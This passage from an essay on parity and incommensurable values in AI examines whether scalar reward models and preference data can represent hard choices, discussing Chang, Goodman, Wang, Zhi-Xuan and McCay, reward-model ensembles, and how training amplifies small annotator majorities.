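However, counting conflicts of basic goods would miss other cases of parity. Sorbet and pie, for example, both offer the same kind of value, the pleasure of eating. Chang thinks choosing a haircut or a toaster can be hard in her sense. If she is right, two jokes or two opening paragraphs could also be on a par. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that hard choices may be much more common than we suppose, because they depend on how the options are related and not on how much is at stake. But these examples show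 only that parity is possible in small matters, not that it explains many of the close votes in a preference dataset.

### Should machines return hard choices to people?

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that developers design machines to recognise hard choices. She argues that machines should face hard choices as we do if they are to choose for us and share our values. She would let a machine toss a coin when its options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, but when they are on a par, it should stop and wait for a person, who can commit to one of them.

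Goodman uses parity to argue that machine learning should not decide some questions. Training requires an objective function, which turns a complex problem into a single number. If Alice picks pie over sorbet, we cannot infer that she thinks pie is better or equally good, because the two may be on a par, but the Bradley–Terry loss treats her pick as evidence of a higher reward. Goodman thinks that some competing definitions of fairness are also on a par, and that only people can commit to one of them. Once they have, developers can build that definition into an AI system, so his argument leaves room for a scalar objective.

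In *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) likewise argue that fully autonomous robots cannot create reasons by committing themselves, as Chang thinks people can. They add that an option's value does not rise linearly with its measurable features. This makes options harder to assess, but it doesn't rule out a scalar reward, because a neural network can learn that a longer answer is better up to a point and worse beyond it.

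In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) raises several objections to Chang's proposal. A self-driving car may meet many hard choices on one journey, and handing each one back to the driver would be useless or dangerous. We have also long relied on ordinary software that cannot recognise hard choices, so Chang needs to explain why AI should meet a higher standard. Wang's own explanation is that AI systems take on more general tasks with less supervision.

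Unlike the car, a chatbot can explain the considerations on each side and leave the decision to the user. If a person asks whether to report a colleague for fraud, a reward model can score that kind of answer higher than either "yes" or "no". A scalar reward can therefore train a chatbot to return a hard choice to the user, even though the scale cannot represent parity. This depends on annotators rewarding such answers when the choice is hard and rejecting them as evasive when it isn't.

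Returning the choice also leaves the commitment to the user, who will have to live with the decision about the colleague. An annotator who committed to loyalty or to honesty could label the data consistently, but would be making the user's decision for them.

### Can a model recognise that it faces a hard choice?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally against scalar rewards. If an AI system fills the gaps in people's preferences with a score, it may steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they have decided which they prefer. They suggest richer representations instead, such as ranges of utility or rewards with several components.

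Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the view that rational agents must have complete preferences. A common argument for that view is that incomplete preferences can lead an agent into bad trades. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but cannot rank B against either. It might swap A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with something worse than it started with. But the agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, it would refuse to swap B for A. An annotator who followed the same rule, having chosen B over A+, would also choose B over A. Her choices would form the order B, A+, A, even though she still could not rank B against either of the others.

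Their argument is stronger against some uses of a scalar reward than others. They accept that people are usually willing to weigh their values against one another within a given context, so a local utility function can represent their preferences there. A scalar reward model for summaries of news articles may therefore be reasonable. Such a model is harder to defend for a general assistant that must also answer questions about careers, religion and medical treatment.

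Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal, and calls the failure to detect such cases the identification problem. A method that adds up weighted objectives can't detect them because it always returns a ranking or an exact tie. A Pareto front keeps every option for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. It doesn't identify hard choices either. Preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake can both be on it because the cake tastes better, even though the choice is easy. Uncertainty in a model's output doesn't help, since the model may assign two options equal probabilities because they are equally good or because it lacks information.

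Wang argues that this makes preference data unreliable. A person who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed the preference while deliberating. One choice cannot show which. Wang also claims that choice behaviour alone can never clearly separate incomparability from equality or uncertainty. This seems too strong for equality, because the small-improvement test, which Wang also uses, relies on a difference in choices. The claim is more plausible for uncertainty, as the porter's choices show.

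Wang also doubts that adding an "incommensurable" button would solve the problem, because most annotators would need training in philosophy to use it properly. But annotators can compare B with A and then with A+ without knowing the term. Nielsen and Rigotti gave participants separate buttons for "exactly the same" and "I don't know", but this did not establish why participants could not rank a pair.

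Wang proposes using several reward models with slightly different weights. The system prefers an option if every model scores it highest, and otherwise the choice counts as hard. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury whose members each have an acceptable ranking. In the example below, one model gives accuracy 40 per cent of the weight and kindness 60 per cent, and the other reverses these weights.

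| Answer | Accuracy | Kindness | Score with 40% on accuracy | Score with 60% on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 5 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| A | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| A with a small correction | 5.5 | 8 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| A with a large correction | 7 | 8 | 7.6 | 7.4 |

The two models disagree about whether A is better than B, and they still disagree after a small correction to A. After a large correction, both prefer A. This is a version of Aumann's approach that uses several utility functions, so it can represent gaps in a ranking but not cycles.

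Disagreement between reward models is hard to interpret. Models trained on limited data may disagree because none of them has learned people's preferences accurately. Wang insists that uncertainty about the right weights is different from there being no uniquely right weights, but both produce the same disagreement. More data should reduce the disagreement if the cause is uncertainty. If developers set the weights by hand instead of learning them from data, they have to decide which weights are acceptable, and accepting a wider range will make more choices count as hard.

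### Can a model resolve a hard choice?

An agent that could detect a hard choice would still face what Wang calls the resolution problem. It must deliberate until it prefers one option, without learning new facts. A coin toss selects an option but leaves the agent without a preference. People can reconsider their aims and priorities, which may change who they are. Wang argues that no known technology lets AI agents revise their objectives in a comparable way, because people still design the procedures that change those objectives.

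It isn't clear that we should want AI systems to have this ability. An agent that could revise its objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours, and its decisions would be harder to explain. Wang thinks the ability might be justified when an arbitrary choice would be inappropriate and waiting for a person would take too long, but does not conclude whether AI systems should have it.

The legal scholar McCay thinks incommensurable values may limit how far AI can replace people. In *AI & Society* (2025), he argues that an AI system could excel at many tasks and still fail to deal rationally with such values, which would make it "superishintelligent" rather than superintelligent. His main example is legal work, and LSJ's *Apples, oranges and interdisciplinary teams* describes his view that lawyers sometimes have to weigh values with no common metric.

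In a later post, *An incommensurability benchmark*, McCay accepts that AI models may improve at handling hard choices and proposes a kind of Turing test to measure this. An ordinary benchmark needs correct answers, which hard choices don't have. Judges could instead assess whether a model notices the conflict, gives relevant reasons and avoids claiming that one option is clearly better. A model could pass by imitating how careful people write about dilemmas, so the test would not show how it chooses when it acts, just as writing well about dilemmas doesn't show how a person would choose.

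### Acting without a measure of value

The most practical reply to all these arguments is that any system that acts must choose somehow. Waiting for a person to decide, tossing a coin and refusing to answer are also choices with consequences. A score can guide the choice without measuring how valuable each option is.

Wang's example of liver transplants shows how this can work. Researchers have simulated an allocation rule that ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. The rule produces a single ranking for each liver, and nobody has to believe that distance and illness are amounts of the same thing to use it. The conflict between fairness to patients in different regions and the total number of deaths arises earlier, when people decide how large the penalty should be. The researchers identified the rules that were worse than some other rule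 in every respect and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

This reply answers the claim that a scalar reward must rest on a false theory of value. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the score hides who made the decision. Policymakers can see the penalty in the transplant rule and argue about it. A reward model's trade-offs, such as how much kindness makes up for a factual error, are learned from thousands of votes and not written down anywhere in the model.

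Training can also turn a small majority among annotators into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. Suppose annotators find two answers on a par and their forced picks happen to split 52 to 48. The fitted reward gap is only 0.08. But if the reference policy gives only these two answers, equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the trained model gives the slightly favoured answer 83 per cent of the time. If another group of annotators split 48 to 52, a model trained on their picks would give the other answer just as often.
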